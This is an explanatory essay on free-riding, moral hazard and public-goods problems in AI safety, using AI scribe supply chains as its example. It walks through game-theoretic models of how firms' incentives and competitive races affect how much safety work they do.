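# Free-riding and moral hazard in AI safety among many firms, compared with product safety in other industries

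## Why firms make safe products, and who makes an AI product

Free-riding and moral hazard are two reasons a firm may put less work into safety than its customers, its competitors or the public would like. A firm free-rides when it benefits from other firms' safety work and contributes less than its share. Moral hazard arises when others cannot observe how careful a firm is and also bear part of the loss if it is careless. Both matter for artificial intelligence because an AI product usually passes through several firms before anyone uses it, and because a serious failure at one AI company can hurt its rivals. Aircraft makers, drug companies, software companies, nuclear plant operators and chemical manufacturers faced these problems earlier and have dealt with them in different ways, with very different results.

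### The firms behind one AI product

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribe it and draft a clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) opens with an app of this kind that involves at least four organisations. One trains a general-purpose language model. The app's developer then fine-tunes that model by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples from two unrelated hospitals.

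Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, ran more than 13,000 public documents through a language model and found about 9,700 organisations with some part in the AI industry. Some, such as Nvidia and TSMC, design or manufacture chips. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power, while Scale AI and Mercor source and label data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are upstream developers, which build general-purpose models that downstream firms adapt or put into products. The map is densest around the big developers, because the search started from 36 of them, and it misses deals kept private, so a clinic would probably struggle to find its own suppliers on it.

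For a typical scribe the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Firm | What it can do for safety | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Cover many accents, patient groups and specialties; label accurately | Its own recordings and labels, but little of the notes that result |
| Cloud provider | Keep the service running and patient data secure | How its machines are performing, but not whether a note is right |
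| Upstream developer | Test the model for invented statements; warn customers before changing it | How it trained the model, but not the consulting room |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model | Choose suitable medical examples; retest after adapting | Its own examples and tests, but little of the original training |
| Application maker | Write the instructions to the model; design the screen on which doctors catch errors | Its own tests and how often doctors use the product, but hardly any outcomes for patients |
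| Clinic | Run a pilot; train staff; give doctors time to check notes | The patient and the finished note, but often not the model or its training data |

One company can fill several rows of the table. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who is an engineer at the scribe maker Suki, notes that some vendors own all of the speech recognition and language technology they sell, some own part of it, and some none. It also describes a firm missing from the table, the supplier of the clinic's electronic health records, such as Epic or Oracle Health. That supplier limits what a scribe can display and how a doctor can edit it, so the same scribe may behave differently in two hospitals.

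*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three causes of the gaps in the right-hand column: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when parts are combined, so they stay hidden until the product is in use. A small example is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm gives a model ahead of anything the user types. Several firms in a chain can each add one, and according to *Position is Power* (2025) each firm sees only its own.

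Taking the product apart afterwards does not help much either. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, in which nobody can easily separate what each ingredient contributed. They add that an update to the upstream model can break products built on it, and that the downstream firm may have no way to reverse the effect. These problems matter more if the upstream model is the main ingredient, as it may be. *An LLM-Based Comparison of Ambient AI Scribes for Clinical Documentation* tested five commercial scribes against a general-purpose OpenAI model with no medical fine-tuning, which scored about as well as the leading products. The consultations were simulated and language models did the scoring, so the result only suggests that much of a scribe's quality may come from a company the clinic has no contract with.

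### What makes a firm take care

Firms have three ordinary reasons to make safe products: customers, liability and regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined each of these for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. To see how bad things could get, they mostly assumed that companies were motivated only by profit, though they did not believe this.

The first reason firms make safe products is that customers want them. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) notes that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes, and a carmaker with a bad record loses sales for years. This incentive works only if buyers know how safe the product is, either before they buy or by watching what happens to others, and care enough to pay more or go elsewhere. The firm must also know how safe its product is and expect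 to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter.

A clinic choosing an AI scribe will find it hard to judge how safe each product is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes, counting only errors that remained after review by AI models instructed to reject every doubtful finding. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In a sample of notes, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied, so two vendors' published error rates may not be comparable. The researchers were not given a version number for any of the three products, so a clinic reading the study cannot be sure that the scribe on sale is the one they tested.

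Liability is the threat of having to pay for harm after it happens. It works only if a victim notices the harm, can trace it to a particular firm and can persuade a court, and if the firm has enough money to pay. Under some legal rules, the victim must also prove carelessness. Askell and colleagues thought several of these conditions would be hard to meet for AI. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could cover.

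When an AI scribe's note contains an error, the cause is hard to trace. If the note lists the wrong drug, the fault might lie in the microphone, the speech recognition, the language model, the screen layout or a hurried doctor. Biro and colleagues note that, by precedent, the clinician is responsible for whatever goes into the record. The American Medical Association objects to holding only the clinician responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association argues developers and organisations that deploy clinical AI have their own duties, since doctors do not control most of what those developers and organisations do.

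Finally, regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. They must be able to judge the risk, or they will be too strict or too lax. They also need penalties that firms take seriously and enough reach that a company cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere. Regulation that works may benefit the firms it binds, too. OpenAI gives the example of airlines, which do better business because governments are vigilant about safety. AI scribes in England's health service have had much less scrutiny. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 in use, none of which fell under the rules for medical devices.

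### Four terms and two settings

The three incentives fail in different ways, and economists have names for the main ones.

An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the firm whose choice produces it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall, which covered over 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. A buyer can weigh the risk of bad brakes against the price, but a pedestrian the car might hit has no say in the sale. Patients are in a similar position with scribes, since the clinic chooses the product and the patient may be harmed if it records the wrong allergy.

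A **public good** is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. A street lamp is the usual example. If a scribe maker published a reliable way to catch invented diagnoses, the method would also be a public good, because every competitor could adopt it.

**Free-riding** means benefiting from others' safety effort while contributing less than one's own share. For example, suppose the households on a private road share the bill for a streetlamp. If one household refuses to pay, it still gets the light. But if enough households refuse for this reason, the road stays dark, even though each would rather pay its share than go without the lamp.

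**Moral hazard** means taking too little care because others bear part of the loss and cannot observe one's effort. A driver with a fully insured hire car may take speed bumps faster than they would in their own car. The hire company pays for the worn suspension and cannot tell which customer wore it out.

A household can openly refuse to pay for the lamp, and its neighbours may have no way to make it pay. The driver, by contrast, relies on the company not seeing the rough driving. With a camera in the car, the company could charge for it. This difference is the reason for keeping the two settings separate.

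In one setting, the firms are rivals. Two upstream developers sell competing models, each can use safety research that the other publishes, and both suffer if the public loses confidence in AI. They have made no commitments to each other, and competition law limits what they may agree. Free-riding is the main worry here, and better information would not solve it. In the other setting, firms form a chain of suppliers and buyers, like those behind the scribe. These firms have contracts, so a buyer can in principle pay for careful work, demand tests or insist on a warranty. But the buyer often cannot check the supplier's work, so moral hazard is the typical problem.

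Contracts can shift losses as well as prevent them. In an indemnification clause, for example, one party promises to cover the other's legal costs or damages. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the doctors' association has singled out such clauses in vendors' contracts. Because patients don't sign these contracts, two firms that could observe each other perfectly might still agree on less care than patients would want.

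A company can be in both settings at once. OpenAI sells its models through Google Cloud, according to supply-chain data that Cen and colleagues collected, and Google trains models that compete with OpenAI's. The distinction therefore applies to relationships between firms, not to the firms themselves.

### The question about medicines

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, were mainly concerned with competition between companies. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one cuts its testing to move faster, its chance of coming first rises and the others' chances fall, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. If they all do, each has about the same chance as before, but all the products are more dangerous. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which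 everyone would be better off if all took care, but each expects to do better by not taking care.

The paper gives a condition for when a company will take care. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. Let *a* be its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Then care is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

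In an invented example, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Carelessness gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both firms end up with 1 when they could have had 3. If courts, regulators or angry customers reduce a careless firm's payoff by 2 on average, *c* falls to 2 and *d* to −1. Care then gives the higher payoff in both cases, so neither firm has to trust the other. Trust matters if the penalty falls only on a firm that is careless alone, perhaps because customers can then switch to a safer rival. In that case *c* is 2 but *d* stays at 1, and care gives the higher payoff only if *p* is above one half, so a firm has to believe that its rival will probably be careful too.

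Askell and colleagues consider an obvious objection to this. Speed is valuable in many industries, and a drug company that reaches the market first can make a great deal of money, yet there is no general race to the bottom on the safety of medicines. Askell also gave a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, on why such races are not more common in private markets.

They answered that firms in established industries already have to bear more of the cost of their failures. Government regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure together raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. Drug companies still race, but they cannot gain much by skipping safety work. AI companies had the same kinds of incentives, but the incentives were weaker. On this account, the danger came from that weakness, and competition made it worse.

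This paper is the starting point for comparing AI with product safety in other industries, but it is weak evidence for the comparison. It offers its answer as the most plausible explanation and does not test it against the history of medicines or any other product. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which it says might not hold for AI. Its remark that little regulation was aimed at AI describes the situation in 2019.

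They also left two other explanations open in a footnote. The best strategy in a technological race may be to follow closely and let someone else lead, in which case rushing helps a company less than they assumed. Or some unidentified factor may discourage companies from cutting corners on safety, in AI as well as in other industries. If either explanation is right, law deserves less credit for safe medicines, and a race between AI companies is less of a threat than they feared.

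## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Rivals can free-ride on a safety method that one company publishes, but they gain very little from much other safety work, such as a better filter that a company puts on its own chatbot.

### Applying the two tests

A public good is neither rivalrous nor excludable. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives an international example of each combination. An oil reserve is rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous, which makes it a **club good**. Ocean fish are rivalrous, and it is hard to stop anyone from catching them. A stable climate is a public good.

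Parts of AI safety fall into at least three of these groups:

| Part of AI safety | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can its owner keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Incident data | No | Yes, until someone publishes them | Club, or public once published |
| Evaluation methods | No for procedures; test questions can wear out | Only if they stay secret | Public or club |
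| The industry's reputation | No, though one firm can damage it for all | Hardly | Public among AI firms |
| Safeguards in one firm's product | Yes, for the staff and computing power they need | Yes | Mostly private |
| Absence of a catastrophe | No | No | Public |

Safety research becomes a public good when a firm publishes it. Until then, the firm can keep the results to itself. The inputs remain private goods even after publication, because an engineer working for one lab is unavailable to others.

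A company's records of its own model's failures would also be useful to competitors, but the company can keep them private. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list what only the companies can see: users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and internal test results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect firms to treat collections of rare failures as a competitive advantage, and so to repeat mistakes that other firms have already found. When firms share such records only among themselves, as in some industry bodies, the records become a club good.

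Evaluation methods are partly public goods. Anyone can copy a published testing procedure, but a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass, which makes a good score weak evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep some questions secret, even if they want everyone to be safer.

The industry's reputation, which rival developers share, is a less obvious case. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled a group's reputation as built up from those of its members, when outsiders see each member's record imperfectly. The working-paper version (Tirole, 1993) explains that outsiders would have no use for the group's reputation if they saw everyone's conduct perfectly, and that members would have no reason to protect it if outsiders saw none of their conduct. Newcomers can also suffer for earlier members' conduct. In Tirole's example of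 corruption, a single bad period can leave so much suspicion that even people who arrive afterwards have no incentive to be honest.

Better information about individual firms makes reputation more of a private good. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade the safety practices of nine AI companies. The nonprofit publishes the grades partly to put reputational pressure on each company. A customer who trusts the grades has less reason to blame the whole industry for one company's failure.

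Safeguards inside a product are closer to the brakes on a car. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice helps that chatbot's users, and the firm can charge them for it. But a filter that blocks help with hacking also protects people who have never used the product, so the firm can't charge everyone who benefits. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not put safeguards on the models they use internally. Part of the reason may be that these models have no outside customers to demand safeguards, although a company's researchers may also need an unfiltered model for their work.

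The absence of a catastrophe meets both tests for a public good. If one is avoided, a company that did nothing to prevent it is as safe as a company that did everything, and so are people with no connection to AI. Blomquist and colleagues warn, however, that calling something a global public good makes everyone responsible for it, so it becomes easier to forget that a few developers and governments have most of the power to provide it.

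### How large the shortfall is

Suppose five firms each gain 1 from every unit of safety work that any of them does. Doing *e* units costs a firm *e*²/2, so each further unit costs about *e*. A firm that considers only its own gain stops at *e* = 1, where a further unit would cost about as much as the firm gains from it. But each unit is worth 5 to the group, so the group does best if each firm continues to *e* = 5.

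If each of the five firms does 1 unit of safety work, each receives the benefit of 5 units and pays 0.5, which leaves 4.5. If each does 5 units, each receives the benefit of 25 and pays 12.5, which leaves 12.5. But if four firms do 5 units and the fifth does only 1, the fifth is left with 21 − 0.5 = 20.5. All five would therefore benefit from an agreement to do 5 units each, but any one of them would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it.

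With ten firms, each would still do 1 unit, although the joint optimum would be 10. The shortfall also grows if outsiders benefit. Suppose the public gains another 5 from every unit done by the original five firms. The best level is then 10 units each. Even if the firms cooperated perfectly, they would reach only half of that, because they would not count the public's gain.

Catalini and colleagues use the same reasoning for firms that put AI agents to work and must decide how carefully to check the results. They call this checking verification. One firm's effort makes checking easier for others, because it produces tools, precedents and shared knowledge. Let *v* be a firm's effort, κ(*v*) its cost, and ϑ the fraction of society's loss from bad AI work that the firm itself has to bear. The firm chooses *v* so that

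κ′(*v*) = ϑ × (the loss to society that a little more effort would prevent).

The left side is the cost of that extra effort. Effort would be best for society if ϑ equalled 1. The five-firm example is a special case in which κ′(*v*) = *v*, the group's gain is 5 and ϑ is one fifth, so *v* is again 1. As ϑ falls towards zero, so does the effort. It is hard to dispute that effort is too low when ϑ is below 1, but the size of the shortfall depends on ϑ, which the model takes as given. For real AI companies, ϑ depends largely on the courts, insurers and customers they face.

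### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

So far the example has added up everyone's effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules can make free-riding milder or worse. Safety may depend on whoever does least, like a chain with one bad link, or on whoever does most. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems. For the same five firms, with the same costs and gains, they give these results:

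| Safety depends on | What the firms do separately | Resulting safety | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Each does 1 unit | 5 | 25 |
| The weakest firm | Each does 1 unit, if they settle on the best stable outcome | 1 | 1 |
| The best firm | One does 1 unit, four do nothing | 1 | 5 |

**Total effort.** Searching for flaws in AI models is roughly a total-effort task if firms share what they find and don't all find the same things. In the five-firm example, all the firms free-ride on one another equally. Varian's result is more lopsided because he assumes that each unit of work costs the same but adds less safety than the one before.

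For example, suppose firms A and B rely on a shared system that works with probability *F*/(1 + *F*), where *F* is their total effort. A working system is worth 16 to A and 9 to B, and each unit of effort costs 1. Another unit is worth about 16/(1 + *F*)² to A, which falls to the cost of 1 when *F* = 3. For B, this happens when *F* = 2. So A does 3 units and B does nothing, because the system is already safer than B would pay to make it. The system then works 75% of the time. If the firms chose *F* to maximize their combined benefit minus cost, they would do 4 units and the system would work 80% of the time.

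The firm with the most to lose may be able to leave the work to others if it can commit itself to doing nothing before they decide. If A does this, B does 2 units, and A gets 16 × 2/3, or about 10.7, instead of the 9 it had left after paying for 3 units. The system then works only 67% of the time. Varian showed more generally that, under total effort, letting one firm move first never improves reliability and can reduce it.

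If one chatbot refuses to help plan a cyberattack, the attacker can try another. Protection against this kind of misuse is therefore a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least guarded model that is capable enough to help. In the five-firm example, no firm gains by doing less than the others, because its own safety would fall too, and none gains by doing more. If the firms are identical, each doing 1 unit is also the joint optimum. But they could get stuck at a lower level, such as 0.3 units each, because no firm benefits from improving alone. Varian thought the best of these outcomes was the most likely, and showed that two firms reach it if one can see what the other has done before choosing its own level.

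Safety falls short of the joint optimum when one firm values it less than the others do. If the fifth firm gains only 0.5 from each unit of safety, it stops at 0.5, and the other four have no reason to go further. If all five moved to the joint optimum of 0.9, each of the four would gain 0.12 and the fifth would lose 0.08, so the four could afford to pay the fifth to improve. A careful developer may therefore have a selfish reason to give its safety tools to a careless one. It would not have this reason if safety depended only on the best firm.

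Real developers are not identical. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are expert judgements of company practices, and a poorly graded company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a well-graded one with a strong model. Still, the spread suggests that the weakest-link case with unequal firms applies. Varian also found that if costs differ, adding firms tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high safety costs.

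Some parts of AI safety are **best-shot** public goods, which need to be provided only once. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property, might be one. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, grouped the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI with deflecting an asteroid. One country could solve the problem for everyone and might find it worthwhile to do so alone, at least if it were not racing others.

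In the five-firm example, the firm that does the work gets 0.5 while each of the others gets 1, so every firm would prefer that another do it. Firms A and B have a similar problem. Varian treated best shot as equivalent to total effort, with A doing 3 units and B nothing, but with these numbers there is another stable outcome in which B does 2 and A does nothing. Under total effort, A could add a third unit to B's 2. Under best shot, A would have to do all 3 units itself, and the improvement is worth only about 1.3 to it. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that the shortfall tends to be worse under best shot and milder under weakest link.

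A breakthrough in AI safety protects people only if developers use it. Even if discovery is a best-shot problem, adoption is often a weakest-link problem, especially when the new method is expensive or slows the product.

### Why firms publish safety research anyway

Companies give away a lot of safety research, which may seem odd if it is a public good. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 795 from six leading American universities. These made up about a sixth of the companies' papers on generative AI and about an eighth of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

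The theory allows for firms publishing some safety work. Each firm does some work in the five-firm example, and real firms have private reasons to do more. Researchers build their careers on publications, so a lab that lets them publish can probably hire better people. Published tests may reassure customers, and a method that makes a model more reliable improves the product.

Publishing can also help a company influence its industry's rules. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some internal training measurements and proposed one of them, perplexity, as a reference point for industry safety standards. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the release would help companies agree on common limits. Such an agreement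 would be useful to the public, but it would also be convenient for OpenAI if everyone adopted a measure it already used.

These private reasons should affect the topics firms publish on as well as how much they publish. Strauss and colleagues found that companies concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes issues in actual use, such as medical and financial settings, persuasion, misinformation and invented answers. The researchers suspect that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation. That is plausible, but it would not explain the universities' low share, since they had no products to protect. The universities lacked the companies' data, so the companies' secrecy may have limited what both groups published.

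Most AI companies publish far less than these five. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许悦, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 private AI companies, each worth over a billion dollars at some point. More than half had never led a scientific paper on any subject, and OpenAI alone had nearly 40% of the citations. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals. Even so, the pattern looks a little like Varian's, in which a few firms with a lot at stake do the work and the rest do nothing. It could also simply mean that most start-ups have no research department.

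In the same article, Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, nobody paid Google for it. If that is typical, AI companies need some other reward for sharing, or they will share mainly what they lose little by disclosing.

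Recent evidence suggests that AI developers are becoming more secretive in some areas. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers became less transparent about their general-purpose models in 2025, after becoming more transparent the year before, and that results on tests of responsible AI remain rare for leading models. Outsiders may have no access at all to the most capable systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models that the two companies have not released. Keeping a dangerous model private may well be the right decision, but it also prevents independent researchers from studying it.

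None of this directly measures the shortfall in safety research, because nobody knows how much research would be best. The shortfall could be large even if many papers are published, and the gaps Strauss and colleagues found are better evidence of a shortfall than any total count of papers.

### When safety work also makes models more capable

Some safety research makes a model more useful, which gives firms another reason to fund it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which may help people spot dangerous behaviour and help engineers build a more powerful system. Research on making models reliable similarly improves both safety and capability. Incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content are easier to separate from capability.

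Suppose that in the five-firm example, each unit of safety work also improves a firm's own product and brings it an extra gain of 2, without taking customers from the others. Each firm now does 3 units instead of 1. The joint optimum rises from 5 to 7 units per firm, so firms do three sevenths of it instead of one fifth. But safety work can also make a product worse, and Stanford HAI notes recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. If customers notice the lost accuracy more than the added safety, a firm will do less safety work.

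The extra gain makes sharing harder, because a firm that publishes the work may give away its commercial advantage and, if the result is a more capable model, may also give dangerous abilities to less careful developers. Blomquist and colleagues add that companies that expect to have to share their safety advances may invest less in them, since they would bear the costs and their competitors would benefit. They suggest releasing the safety principles widely while trusted intermediaries hold the sensitive technical details. That would make part of the research a club good, and someone would have to decide who gets access to it.

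A much more radical proposal avoids having to separate safety research from other AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI and let each other see all AI research. To a first approximation, anyone could also run any experiment that an AI researcher could run. The two sides could then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps ban it. The plan would give every developer access to capability research as well as safety findings, so it depends on whether the two governments can stop developers from using what they learn.

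## Shared danger and competition between frontier developers

A frontier developer may move faster than is safe because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and because it gains by getting ahead of its rivals. The five-firm example in the previous section included only the shared danger. A firm that did little safety work saved money but took no customers from the others.

Shared danger and competition can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as one because both make developers move too fast. Developers that sold to separate markets would not be racing each other, but each would still ignore the risk it imposed on the others. If a failure ruined only the developer that caused it, developers might still take large risks to be first.

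### The race to the bottom, premise by premise

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of the argument. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

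For example, suppose team A's capability is 0.3 higher than team B's, and both know it. If B thinks losing to A would be as bad as a disaster, B will give up all its safety to win. A can then keep a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If B would instead get half as much from A's success as from its own, A can raise its safety level to 0.6. B would have to drop to 0.3 to overtake A, and a 30% chance of the full benefit is worth no more to B than a 60% chance of half. The risk of disaster falls to 40%. If the teams were equally capable, neither could keep any safety without being overtaken.

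The argument assumes that a developer benefits from being first. Askell and colleagues list some reasons it might, including that a leader can patent or conceal its methods, secure scarce chips and researchers, and make switching inconvenient for customers. But a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulations. Some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. An AI race may also have no definite end, in which case a developer has most reason to hurry when its rivals are close behind.

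The argument also depends on safety work slowing a developer down. Some safety work, such as interpretability, can speed development up, which weakens the argument somewhat. But if such work speeds development up only a little, it can still lose out to other spending that would bring more speed for the same money.

Another objection is that safety is a competitive advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and calls the result a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This plausibly works for practices that recruits can see, but it probably does little for the ones they can't. Amodei also accepts that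 the race to the bottom is real, and that a careful company speeds up the whole field by leading it.

A disaster would hurt the company that caused it and might destroy it. This gives every developer a reason to be careful, but only in proportion to its own potential losses. Askell and colleagues thought that companies could cut safety until winning was barely worth it. In two models from 2026, a catastrophe would wipe out every developer's business, yet developers may race anyway.

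### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two forces and estimates the size of each. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Because computing power doubles every six months, a lab that slows down has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage. Cutting the capability share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

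Delay gives labs time to learn more about safety, which reduces the danger at every later stage, but it also exposes them for longer to the models they already have. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge matters more. Gan's model sums the monthly danger over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The **value of a month** is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*.

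A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future business of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so none gains ground on the others. Waiting a month costs them only the delay in their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% of their value. They should therefore keep slowing down as long as another month is worth more than that.

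For a lab that waits alone, the month also reduces its chance of the prize, which costs it another 2.5%. And since it produces only a third of the industry's hazard, its delay removes only a third as much danger. It waits only if the value of a month is at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. In general, for *N* labs, it must be at least

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π,

where *r* is the monthly cost of delayed profits, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the baseline, *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

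With these numbers, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule stretches it to 69. Gan also removes each force separately:

| What governs the labs' choices | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Only the prize: each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Only the shared danger: speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
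| Neither force (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the labs already count all the hazard they add, the probability is 33% before the contest is removed, and removing it closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its chances. Quoting the 91% alone as the share of the danger that comes from competition would therefore be a mistake.

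The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 25% for racing labs, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%.

All of these inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the transparency plan in the previous section. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that real labs race, or that they do so because of a prize.

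No value of κ makes labs choose 50% if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The second limit is awkward because surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability should be higher for a takeoff at full speed. Labs could still race in either case. When the danger is that low, shared danger and impatience alone push them past 50%.

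The common rule is also extreme, since a research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. If the labs could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best common rule would leave a 47% probability of catastrophe. Because the rule maximises the labs' joint value, it leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe or from waiting years for better AI.

Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful than the exact percentages. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three did. If every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety, the labs put all the rest into research, and the probability of catastrophe is still 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race.

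Complete openness would work better in the model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, each lab's research would speed up all of them equally, so none could get ahead. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### When rivals can hold each other back

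The labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond to one another during it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, on a scale from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).

A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, and only then. This risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

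The firms can race forever, or they can pace, which eventually means advancing together at exactly the speed of the threshold. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the risk of racing expressed as a constant rate:

| Effective hazard | If *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1 | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
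| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. When the hazard is moderate, both would prefer to go slower, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, because it would otherwise fall behind. When the hazard is high, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing.

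In the middle region, a firm's choice therefore depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races, and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races. The difference is less than 2%, so even a modest chance that the rival would also slow down might be enough to persuade the leader to do so.

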